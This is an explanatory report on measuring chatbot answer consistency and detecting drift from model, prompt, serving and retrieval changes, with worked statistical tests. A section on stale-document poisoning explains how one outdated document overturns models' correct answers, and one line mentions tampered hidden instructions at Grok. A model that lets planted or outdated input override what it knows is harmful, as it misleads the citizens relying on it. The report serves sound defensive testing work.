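Kim, Wu and colleagues asked models 270 real questions about online security and privacy, ten times each. Llama 4 answered the highest share consistently (97.4%), followed by GPT 5.5 (97.0%), Gemini 3.1 (94.4%), Claude 4.7 (92.2%) and Qwen 3 (89.6%). The models ran at their default settings, as they would for an ordinary user. For the three commercial models, this included web search, so some of the inconsistency could come from different search results.

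Answers about the EU's AI Act changed less. Sillberg and colleagues put 100 questions to two chatbots in three runs, and each chatbot gave stable answers to 98. They rated answers as stable only if they had the same meaning. Small differences in detail counted as a "minor variation", while contradictory classifications, conflicting advice or replies about the wrong scenario counted as a "major variation". The custom chatbot had two major variations, and standard ChatGPT had one major and one minor.

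*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, found a similar result in a much shorter test. Two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 items, or 97.2%.

Suzuki's test of the 14 commercial deployments most closely resembles what a chatbot does when it applies an official text. Each prompt paired documents about a blood glucose meter with one requirement from US guidance. The model had to choose "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times a day for two days.

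Under one requirement, a study should include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The two definite answers relied on different studies described in the same document.

Over the two days, 12 of the 14 deployments changed their verdict on at least one prompt. Within a single day, the number of changed verdicts ranged from none for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 18 of 70 for GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure service. A score of zero is weak evidence of stability, because five matching runs rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run. Suzuki also works for a company that sells a competing system designed to give identical output, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

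The oldest study found the highest rates of instability. In early 2025, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built 500 questions from US appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed. Each question set out the facts and the best arguments for both sides, and the model had to say who should win. They asked each of three models every question 20 times at temperature 0, and counted a question as unstable if at least one reply favoured a different party from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had a fixed temperature of 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

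| Study | Material | Runs | What counted as a change | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Wu and colleagues | 270 security questions | 10 | Average entailment score of 0.5 or less | 2.6% to 10.4% |
| Sillberg and colleagues | 100 questions on the AI Act | 3 | Any rating other than "stable" | 2% |
| *AusClinBench* | 284 items on clinical policy | 2 | Disagreement between the two runs | 2.8% |
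| Suzuki | 70 document assessments | 5 in one day | A different verdict | 0% to 26% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | 500 hard legal questions | 20 | A different winning party | 10.6% to 50.4% |

### Why the rates are so far apart

The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases that had divided experienced judges, and had a model summarise both sides' arguments with equal strength. The three models' answers matched the court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time, which is close to chance. If "party 1" and "party 2" have nearly equal scores, a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. Sillberg and colleagues instead asked for general guidance on a published law, where the answer is often in the text.

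In NerdWallet's test, too, the chatbots got nearly everything right on three quiz questions from the US tax authority, each with a single correct answer, but were less consistent on four open-ended questions that involved personal details. One chatbot ranked FreeTaxUSA first among tax software for one tester and TurboTax first for another. NerdWallet does not report how often the answers differed, and three testers are too few to estimate it well.

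When Siebers and Frantz repeated their questions to DeepSeek, the wording of its answers was far more similar for simple facts, such as a paper's reference (an average similarity of 0.92), than for reasons (0.55). A chatbot should therefore answer "How long do I have to contest a fine?" more consistently than "Is my reason for contesting it good enough?" Answers may also vary when a question leaves out a necessary fact, even if the law is simple. For the pensioner with a £33,000 pension, an answer could plausibly begin with either "no" or "it depends".

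A question that is a close call for one model may not be for another, so a tester can't assume that two chatbots will be unstable on the same questions. Only 24 of the 500 legal questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

Some models also give more consistent answers than others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models predict people's survey answers ten times at temperature 0.2. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both survey questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77 on one and 0.60 on the other.

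The same model's replies can vary more through one service than another. Suzuki found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the text of its reply on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's service but only 2 through Amazon's. A published rate for the model may not apply to the service an operator uses, so the operator has to test that service.

The number of runs also affects how often a test finds differing answers. If a chatbot gives an unusual answer to a question 5% of the time, a difference would appear in 14% of three-run tests like Sillberg and colleagues' and 64% of 20-run tests like Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's.

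The chance that two runs of a prompt disagree doesn't grow with the number of runs, unlike the chance that the verdict changes at least once. Through OpenAI's service, GPT-6 Luna changed its verdict at least once in five runs on 20% of Suzuki's prompts. In the same replies, two randomly chosen runs of a prompt disagreed 10% of the time.

The definition of "same" can matter even more. For Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's service, the verdict changed on 16% of Suzuki's prompts, the passages cited as evidence on 33%, and the full text on 100%. A headline could accurately give any of these figures as the model's instability rate.

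The strictest definition of a contradiction isn't always the most useful. Kim, Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether HTTPS, the secure connection behind the padlock in a browser, means that a site is safe. One reply from Claude 4.7 says HTTPS guarantees that the connection is encrypted and that the site really has the web address it claims. Another says it guarantees only encryption. The researchers reasonably count this as a contradiction. But both replies tell the user that HTTPS does not make a site safe, so a tester who compares operative answers would count them as the same.

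## Detecting changes of model over weeks and months

Chance and rounding make answers scatter around a steady pattern. The pattern itself moves when somebody changes part of the system, and users often don't hear about it. Besides the official text in the index, at least five things can change without notice:

- The model behind a general label. The vendor can point the label at a newer model and keep the name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one label, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.
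- The vendor's hidden instructions. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, three times. The company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.
- The serving software, which runs the model on the vendor's machines. Faults in it degraded some of Claude's replies in August and September 2025.
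- Safety filters. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March 2023 but only 5 in June. A stronger safety layer was the likely reason, according to Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*.
- The operator's own prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic added a length limit to the instructions of Claude Code, its programming tool, and withdrew it four days later because it had made the tool worse at coding.

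### Pinned versions expire

An operator can stop the vendor from swapping models by specifying a pinned version, but vendors retire old models. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 named in GOV.UK Chat's record reached its end of life on 14 October 2026 on Amazon Bedrock, through which GOV.UK Chat used it. Requests to that version now fail, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Claude Sonnet 4*.

| Date | Event |
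|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | The model launches |
| 7 October 2025 | GDS publishes the record that names it |
| 14 April 2026 | Anthropic announces its retirement |
| 15 June 2026 | Anthropic retires it on its own service |
| 14 October 2026 | Amazon retires it on Bedrock |

The pinned version lasted just under 17 months from launch, and about a year from the publication of the record. The Government Digital Service may well have replaced it earlier. According to the record, it constantly monitors for model updates that may affect the chatbot.

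The two companies' retirement dates for this model are four months apart, so an operator has to check the schedule of the service it buys from. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice on its own service. AWS says it gives six months' notice for most models on Bedrock and 45 days for others. Once a model is retired, nobody outside the vendor can query it, so the tester should collect a last full set of answers before then.

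Vendors can also remove settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. Newer model names are also less informative. The identifier claude-sonnet-5, for example, has no date, so an operator has to read the vendor's documentation to learn whether it always refers to the same release.

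### Faults that pinning does not prevent

A pinned version fixes the model but not the software that runs it. Anthropic found three faults in that software in 2025, and they affected pinned and unpinned versions alike. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic made this worse on 29 August.
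- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies.
- Also from 25 August, a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

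InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing error affected 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. For customers who used the model through Bedrock, the error affected at most 0.18% of requests, and the other two faults did not affect them.

Anthropic took about a month to start a formal investigation. Its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), says that detailed reports from users helped the company find the faults. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside test would probably have missed the early stage too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, only about two of 200 questions asked once each would have gone to the wrong servers, and those servers might still have answered both correctly.

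If the routing error sent the first message in a conversation to the wrong server, later messages usually went there too. Ten repeats in one conversation could therefore all have hit the fault or all have missed it, which is another reason to start each run in a new conversation.

### How one sentence in a prompt did damage

A vendor can change the software in its own products without changing the model or the programming interface. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes of this kind. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and told users in the product. On 26 March a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On 16 April the company added the length limit, an instruction to keep final responses to at most 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

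Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It had tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a problem. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time.

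An operator can easily make the same mistake with its own prompt. If the prompt asks for shorter answers, a chatbot that explains rules could drop the conditions first and turn "it depends on your total income" into "no".

### Five chatbot configurations, twice a day for 30 days

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the closest thing to a long-running stability test on public chat pages. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five configurations from three vendors the same policy questions twice a day, in fresh temporary chats. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms. These scores are opinions with no answer key, and they probably change more easily than answers about a deadline stated in the official text.

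Slow drift was small. On a scale from −5 to +5, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Except with Mistral, runs 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than runs one day apart. The bigger changes were sudden, and Vasilyev identified three.

| Chatbot | Dates | Change in the answers | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | Comments 16% longer; reforms rated as less effective and less contested | A later knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it |
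| Mistral | From 27 September | Milder scores, lower confidence, comments about three times as long | A renamed option, and later a missing one |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | 8% to 14% of scores were zero, against 2.5% or less on other days | Nothing |

Mistral had announced that it would move accounts to a new interface in phases from 14 September, so two people using it on the same day could have been using different systems. The cause of the other two changes is unknown. The Opus episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which may be a coincidence.

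Vasilyev used a permutation test to check whether the Sonnet change was due to chance. Sonnet's comments averaged 82.5 characters on the six days when it reported the later cutoff and 71.0 on 23 other days. There are 475,020 ways to pick six days out of 29, and fewer than one in 10,000 gives a gap that large. This calculation assumes that neighbouring days are no more alike than distant ones, which may not be true. But on 22 September, in the middle of the episode, Sonnet went back to its old cutoff and its usual comment length for one day, which is hard to explain as a gradual trend.

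A tester who compared 14 September with 12 October would have found the Mistral change but missed the other two, because both Claude models had gone back to normal by then. A monthly test can detect lasting changes but will miss most changes that last only a few days. If running the whole question set every day costs too much, the tester can ask perhaps 20 questions daily, chosen because wrong answers to them would do the most harm, and the rest once a month.

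### A famous comparison from 2023

Chen and colleagues popularised the idea that a chatbot can get worse without notice. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and reported some large declines. For example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. These models are now obsolete, but the dispute about the results still matters to anyone who designs a drift test.

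The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the June model had merely added text around its programs, and that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct. A later version of the original study includes that check. With the extra text removed, the success rate rose from 52% for the earlier model to 70% for the June model, so the change of format had hidden an improvement. In a test of rules, classifying responses by their operative answer instead of their raw text prevents this error.

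The critics also objected to a mathematics test that asked whether numbers were prime. All 500 numbers in the first version were prime, so the right answer was always yes. When the critics tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed the opposite. The later version of the paper uses both kinds of number and still reports a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. The two results may be compatible, because the critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise as not prime. A test of rules has the same weakness if every correct answer is "yes". A chatbot that becomes slightly more inclined to say no will score much lower, even though its knowledge of the rules is no worse than before.

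But the critics agreed that behaviour had changed, and that this can break products built on a model even if the model is still as capable as before. The paper's medical exam results show that an average can hide such changes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one point, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

Churn is the share of questions whose operative answer changes, in either direction, between two tests. It needs a baseline, since some answers would differ even if nobody had changed the system. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey and found that 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. As a baseline, they ran each version twice, and only 2.8% (March) and 7.0% (June) of answers differed, so most of the 27% was a real change.

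### Setting up the comparison

A drift test repeats a fixed set of questions on a schedule, with the same wording, answer key and coding method. Kaplan proposes checking such a test before trusting it, as one would a laboratory scale. He did this with two small open models, measuring traits such as willingness to comply with harmful requests, but three of his checks also suit chatbots that answer questions about rules.

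The tester first runs the whole test twice within a few days and analyses the two sets of answers as if they were months apart. The average difference in accuracy should be close to zero, and the churn between the two runs is the baseline for later comparisons.

An operator can then add a known fault. Kaplan retrained his models on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful, and varied the harmful share. A chatbot operator can simply give a private copy instructions containing the wrong deadline for ten of the 200 questions. If the test misses this fault, it won't detect a real one of that size either.

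When a test finds no change, the tester should also report how large a change the test could have missed. "No significant difference" may mean that the model's answers did not change, or that the test had too few questions to detect a change.

Testers also need to break results down by subject. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, Kaplan's overall score did not change, although two of the traits had clearly shifted. Similarly, a chatbot could get worse on carers' benefits and better on passports while its average stays the same.

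The amount of reasoning also has to stay the same. One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A tester who uses a high reasoning setting could therefore miss a change in the answers the public gets from a chatbot on a low setting.

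### A paired test on 200 questions

Suppose a tester asks a benefits chatbot 200 questions in March and again in June, once each time.

| | Right in June | Wrong in June |
|---|---|---|
| Right in March | 156 | 14 |
| Wrong in March | 4 | 26 |

Accuracy falls from 170 out of 200 (85%) to 160 (80%). Eighteen answers changed between right and wrong, so churn is 9%, assuming the 26 questions answered wrongly both times got the same wrong answers in June as before.

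To judge whether the drop could be luck, the tester looks only at the 18 questions that changed. If the system is the same as before, each change was equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance that 18 tosses give four heads or fewer is 4,048/262,144, or 1.5%. The tester doubles this to account for an equally uneven split in the other direction, which gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.03. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

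Comparing the two results for each question makes the test much more sensitive. If the tester had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 200 questions, *p* would have been about 0.19, and the drop would have looked like noise.

Now suppose that nine questions go from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged and *p* is 1. But if 200 people each ask one of the questions in March and ask it again in June, 18 of them get a different answer. Nine of those people now get the right answer, while the other nine had the right answer in March and may act on a wrong one in June. An operator that publishes only accuracy would report no change.

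### What ordinary variation does to these counts

Churn of 9% is alarming only if the chatbot normally gives the same answer every time. If the random-fault chatbot, which gets any question wrong one time in ten, were given this 200-question test twice, about 36 answers (18%) would differ even if the operator had changed nothing.

Such variation doesn't favour either direction, so it causes few false alarms in the paired test. What it does is hide real changes:

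| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy | Churn | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −5 points | 5% | 0.002 |
| 14 | 4 | −5 points | 9% | 0.03 |
| 28 | 18 | −5 points | 23% | 0.18 |
| 9 | 9 | None | 9% | 1 |

Accuracy falls by the same amount in the first three rows, but in the third it is no longer distinguishable from luck.

Repeating each question on both dates removes most of this noise. If the random-fault chatbot answers every question ten times in March and ten times in June, and the tester compares the most common answers, fewer than one question in 200 will appear to change by chance. But the most common answer stays the same when a question drops from ten right answers in ten to six, even though four people in ten now get a wrong answer. The tester should also compare each question's share of right answers on the two dates.

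More repeats can't make up for too few questions. If a test has 200 questions, and nine answers change from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is about plus or minus four points, so a real fall of three points could easily go unnoticed. If answers changed at the same rate, the tester would need nearly 800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

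### Comparing whole distributions of replies

Some tests check only whether two sets of replies could have come from the same system, not whether the replies are right. They don't need an answer key, and they can detect a change before it affects any answer a key would check.

Model equality testing, developed by Gao and colleagues, compares the text of replies. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues tested, the tester sends each of 25 prompts ten times on each of two dates and keeps the first 50 tokens of every reply. Software counts the positions where two replies have different tokens. If replies from different dates differ more than replies from the same date, the system may have changed. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the software randomly reassigns the dates among the replies many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large.

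The same shuffle works on coded answers. If in March all ten runs of a question give 30 days, and in June four give 30 days and six give 14, only about 1% of shuffles produce a difference that large. Among 200 questions, though, one or two such results can occur by chance, so the tester should repeat the question before announcing a change.

Chauvin and colleagues propose a cheaper method that tracks the log probabilities some vendors return for the most likely next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for a one-token reply, and records these values ten times on each date. Suppose the average for "Hello" moves from −0.2 to −0.5 and the average for "Hi" from −1.9 to −1.3. The changes are 0.3 and 0.6, so the test result is their average, 0.45. Shuffling the dates, as before, shows how often chance alone gives a result that high.

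They compared the two methods and a set of 100 algebra questions on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The alterations included extra training and removing some of a model's parameters.

| Method | Chance of a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one | Yearly cost of one sample an hour | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 88% | $332 | Replies and an answer key |
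| Model equality testing | 67% | $146 | Replies |
| Tracking probabilities | 92% | $0.14 | Word probabilities |

Random guessing would score 50% in the second column. Tracking probabilities was the most sensitive method and could detect a single extra step of training. Many real updates are far larger than the alterations in this test, so model equality testing should do better in practice than its 67% here.

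The main obstacle is getting access to probabilities. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. A public chatbot page normally shows none, so an outside tester has only the replies to work with. An operator may be able to get probabilities from its vendor, but a one-letter prompt sent straight to the model bypasses the operator's own prompt and filters, so it cannot reveal changes in them. Vendors can also block this kind of test. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter.

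Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. All but three involved open models, which users might have expected to be more stable because anyone can download the originals. None of the 19 OpenAI services showed a change. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. No company confirmed any of the suspected changes, so the count is an estimate.

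These methods are best used as alarms that prompt a tester to run the full question set. They can't show whether the vendor replaced the model or moved it to different chips, or whether the change will give any citizen a different deadline.

### Testing every week without false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a test that runs every week, because the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will soon start ignoring the alerts.

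Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, reduce false alarms by setting stricter limits. Chauvin and colleagues calculated a reading for each service every hour and reported a change only if the reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. A limit like that prevents nearly all false alarms but misses small changes.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can detect small changes that last. E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement on their own rule. Suppose a chatbot normally gets 170 of 200 questions right, with a weekly standard deviation of 4. The tester allows half a standard deviation for chance, which gives a target of 168. Each week, the tester adds any shortfall from 168 to a running total, or subtracts any surplus, and resets the total to zero if it becomes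 negative. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds 20, or five standard deviations.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 171 | 168 | 164 | 165 | 163 | 164 | 164 | 163 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 |

No weekly score is under 158. That is three standard deviations below the average, a common threshold for flagging a single result. But the chart adds up the small shortfalls and raises an alarm in week 8. If the weekly scores follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once every 930 weeks on average.

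The baseline for such a chart should stay fixed until the tester deliberately resets it, for example after a known change of model. If the baseline is an average that updates every week, it will fall along with a slow decline, and the chart will never raise an alarm. Churn needs a separate chart comparing each week's answers with those from the baseline period, because the accuracy chart would stay flat if nine answers changed from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right.

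## Changes in the retrieved text, and telling the causes apart

A chatbot's answers can change when retrieval supplies different passages, even if nobody has changed its model or instructions. On a chart of weekly scores, this looks just like a model update, but the two problems need different fixes, such as correcting an outdated web page or reversing a bad update.

### From fifth place to sixth

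Suppose a benefits chatbot gives its model the five passages that best match each question. A pensioner asks, "My pension is £33,000. Do I have to give you back my heating payment?" The correct answer is that it depends on the pensioner's total taxable income. The scores in this table are invented.

| Passage | Similarity score | Place on Monday | Place on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get the payment | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
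| The £35,000 limit | 0.86 | 2 | 2 |
| How the tax authority collects the money | 0.83 | 3 | 3 |
| Payment dates for this winter | 0.81 | Not yet published | 4 |
| How to opt out | 0.79 | 4 | 5 |
| Which income counts, including savings interest | 0.77 | 5 | 6 |

On Monday, the five passages the model receives include the one explaining which income counts, and the model replies that it depends. On Tuesday, a department publishes this winter's payment dates. The new page ranks fourth because it mentions pensioners and heating payments, which match the question well. The passage on income keeps its wording and score but drops to sixth, so the model doesn't receive it. The model now has only a £33,000 pension and a £35,000 limit to base its answer on, and it replies "no".

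Each reply is a reasonable reading of the five passages retrieved that day. Four of the five are the same on both days, so a tester who checked only how much the two lists overlap would see little wrong. Passages that state exceptions may be especially likely to rank near the cut-off, because they often use words that the question lacks, such as "savings interest", which this pensioner didn't mention.

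### What moves a passage

Edits to official pages are the simplest cause. The developers' page *Message Queue consumption* describes how GOV.UK Chat updates its index throughout the day to match the website. When a department edits a page, software splits the new version into passages, compares them with the indexed ones and replaces only those that differ. When a department withdraws a page, the software deletes its passages. If the software hits an unexpected error, it discards the update and does not retry, because somebody has to fix the code first. Until then, the chatbot may keep using the old text while the website shows the new version.

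New pages can push old ones out of the search results, as in the heating example. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured how often this happens. They put about 7,920 documents in an index, ran 100 searches and recorded the top 50 results of each. After they added about 1,980 more documents, roughly 80% of the original results were still in the top 50. Those results kept exactly the same order, so the new documents had only pushed the lowest-ranked ones out of the top 50.

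The 80% figure is about what one would expect, since the new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection. Adding one page to an index of 700,000 passages will change the results of very few searches. But a department that changes a rule may publish several pages on it within days, and these all compete for the same few places in the search results.

The way software cuts pages into passages also affects which text is retrieved. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* records that GOV.UK Chat's developers decided against a Google search service in March 2025, partly because its automatic cutting could be adjusted only by size. Suppose a section gives the £35,000 limit and then adds that savings interest counts as income. If the software cuts at headings, both sentences stay in one passage. If it cuts by size, the boundary may fall between them, and the passage containing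 the sentence about interest must then rank in the top five separately. GOV.UK Chat cuts at headings, so an editor can cause the same split by adding a subheading, without changing the rule's wording.

Replacing the embedding model, which turns text into numbers for the search, can change the retrieved text for far more questions. GOV.UK Chat used an OpenAI embedding model in March 2025 and Amazon's Titan by October. Wang and Tallent compared three embedding models on 5,000 documents and found that any two shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. They did not check whether the answers changed. Two different lists can both contain the right rule, especially if several pages state it. Still, a tester should expect more changed answers after such a switch than after an ordinary day's publishing.

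An operator can also change how much weight the ranking gives to each type of document. The Government Digital Service drew up such weights with its content specialists after reviewing every type of document on GOV.UK. In the heating example, the software might multiply each similarity score by 0.9 for news pages and by 1 for guidance. If the page of payment dates counts as news, its score falls from 0.81 to 0.73, and the passage on income keeps fifth place with 0.77. If the operator later raises the weight for news to 1, the passage on income drops out, and the exception with it, even though nobody published or edited anything that day.

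Many systems save time with approximate search, which compares the question with only some of the passages and can miss a close match. Wang and Tallent built several types of approximate index five times each from the same documents and got identical results every time, which is evidence against approximate search as the cause when answers vary from run to run. However, they had fixed the random seeds, and no new pages were added during the test. A live service that keeps several copies of its index and updates them at slightly different times could still return different passages to two people.

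Canada's AI Answers searches the government's websites and downloads pages when somebody asks a question. The Canada.ca Experience Office chose this design because web content changes often. Searching live avoids outdated copies, but the answer then depends on how the search ranks the pages at that moment and whether they load. Nobody can repeat an earlier search exactly unless the operator saved the pages it returned.

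Earlier messages can change what the software searches for. Someone might mention living in Scotland and then ask, "Do I have to pay it back?" Because that question is unclear by itself, the software may add words from the first message to the search, and passages about Scottish payments may take some of the five places. Starting each test in a new conversation prevents this. But many people ask follow-up questions, so an operator that wants to know what they experience should also test a few conversations that repeat the same messages in the same order.

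### Old and contradictory official pages

Retrieval can also work as intended and deliver a page that is wrong. When Canadian departments graded AI Answers' replies in its third trial, each department found faults in its own web pages. Employment and Social Development Canada found outdated information about how to submit forms and a gap in its guidance on records of employment, which employers issue when someone stops working. The Treasury Board Secretariat found gaps and instructions that were not in plain language. The Experience Office reported that unclear pages led to confusing answers.

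If a department corrects an official page that a chatbot retrieves, the chatbot's answer should change. A tester comparing answers from two dates will then record drift even though nobody has changed the chatbot, so the tester needs a copy of the page from each date.

An outdated document can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which once-correct information had gone out of date, including 100 in law and 70 in platform policy. They first asked models each question without any document, then attached one outdated document to each question a model had answered correctly and asked it again. In a test of about 50 questions per model, a Llama model then got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. When the prompt also told the models to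 follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

Outdated documents can mislead even strong models. GPT-5.5 got at least 92% of the questions right without a document, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

These results matter for official chatbots because operators tell them to rely on the supplied text. That instruction is sensible, since the open models that Ahmed and colleagues tested followed an up-to-date document 97% to 100% of the time. But it also means a chatbot may repeat an old page even when its model has learned the new rule. The experiment was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the model saw only the outdated document. A real chatbot usually gives its model several passages, and some may be current.

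Printing a date on each passage does not help much. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two dates for the question, one when the guidance still applied and one after it had lapsed. The models' answers changed only slightly. When the text also showed when the old guidance stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 pairs. A large Llama model did so in 47 pairs when the limit was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. "Published 3 March 2024" therefore helps a model less than "This deadline applies to fines issued before 1 July".

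A further difficulty is that an old version of a rule can still be the right one. If a deadline changed in July, the old deadline still applies to a driver fined in June, and deleting every superseded page would leave only the new one to retrieve. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which searches of an index holding only current texts returned the wrong version of a provision.

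In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this problem with 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents issued in Bangladesh between 1969 and 2025. The best model got 94% right using retrieval when a single document contained the answer, but the best score was 67% when the answer depended on which of several amendments was in force on a given date. Averaged over all eight types of question, the best model scored 58% with retrieval and 68% when the researchers supplied the correct source documents, so retrieval explained only some of the errors. The documents mix Bangla and English and contain many tables, so plain guidance in one language should be easier.

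Some questions included a confident statement of the wrong version of a rule. No model got more than 28% of these right, even with the official clauses in the same prompt. So a person who writes "I know I only have 14 days" because of an old leaflet may get a different answer from someone who just asks for the deadline.

Two current pages can also contradict each other. If one city page gives 30 days to contest a fine and another gives 14, a small change in wording can decide which page ranks higher and therefore which deadline the chatbot gives. But pages that look contradictory are sometimes both right. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had experts examine real search results for 458 questions. The experts found conflicts due to outdated information in 62, and in another 115 the sources gave different but compatible answers because they covered different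 things. The researchers picked questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how common conflicts are. A chatbot should give the newer rule when one source is outdated, but if one page covers England and the other Scotland, it should explain that the answer depends on where the person lives.

The harm from contradictions is harder to measure. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) gave five models medical abstracts and compared the models' answers with official Australian medicine leaflets. They report that a word-overlap score fell by 18.2% on average when the models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of those most similar to the question, but the fall calculated from their published scores is about 12%. Most of that fall may not be due to contradiction, because scores also fell by about 9% when the models received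 the *least* contradictory abstracts, probably because those abstracts were less relevant.

Operators can search for contradictions before users run into them. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes a method in which a language model breaks each document into small facts with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "parking fine, deadline, 30 days". Software then groups the facts by subject and attribute and lists the documents that give different values. The matching is literal, so "30 days" and "thirty days" would count as a conflict, and somebody has to check the list. In several of their tests, the retrieved passages contradicted each other even though the answer was right. A tester who looks only at answers would miss the contradiction, and another run could give the wrong answer. *Conflict-Aware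 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar check that compares each new passage with existing ones when it is added to the index.

An operator can also measure how much old versions in its own index affect the chatbot's answers. *ContextNest* (2026) includes a test with 30 questions about facts that differ between archived and current documents. The same model answers them once with the archived versions in the index and once without. A large gap between the scores would justify cleaning up the index.

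### What the log has to contain

To find the cause of a changed answer, the operator needs a record of everything that went into both replies.

| Log entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| The question, earlier messages and the text used for the search | Earlier messages can change the search |
| Model version, prompt version, temperature and reasoning setting | A replay has to use the same ones |
| Embedding model, ranking weights and number of passages given to the model | Each can change which passages the model receives |
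| Identifier, full text and scores of the top 20 passages | An exception in sixth place is invisible in a log of five |
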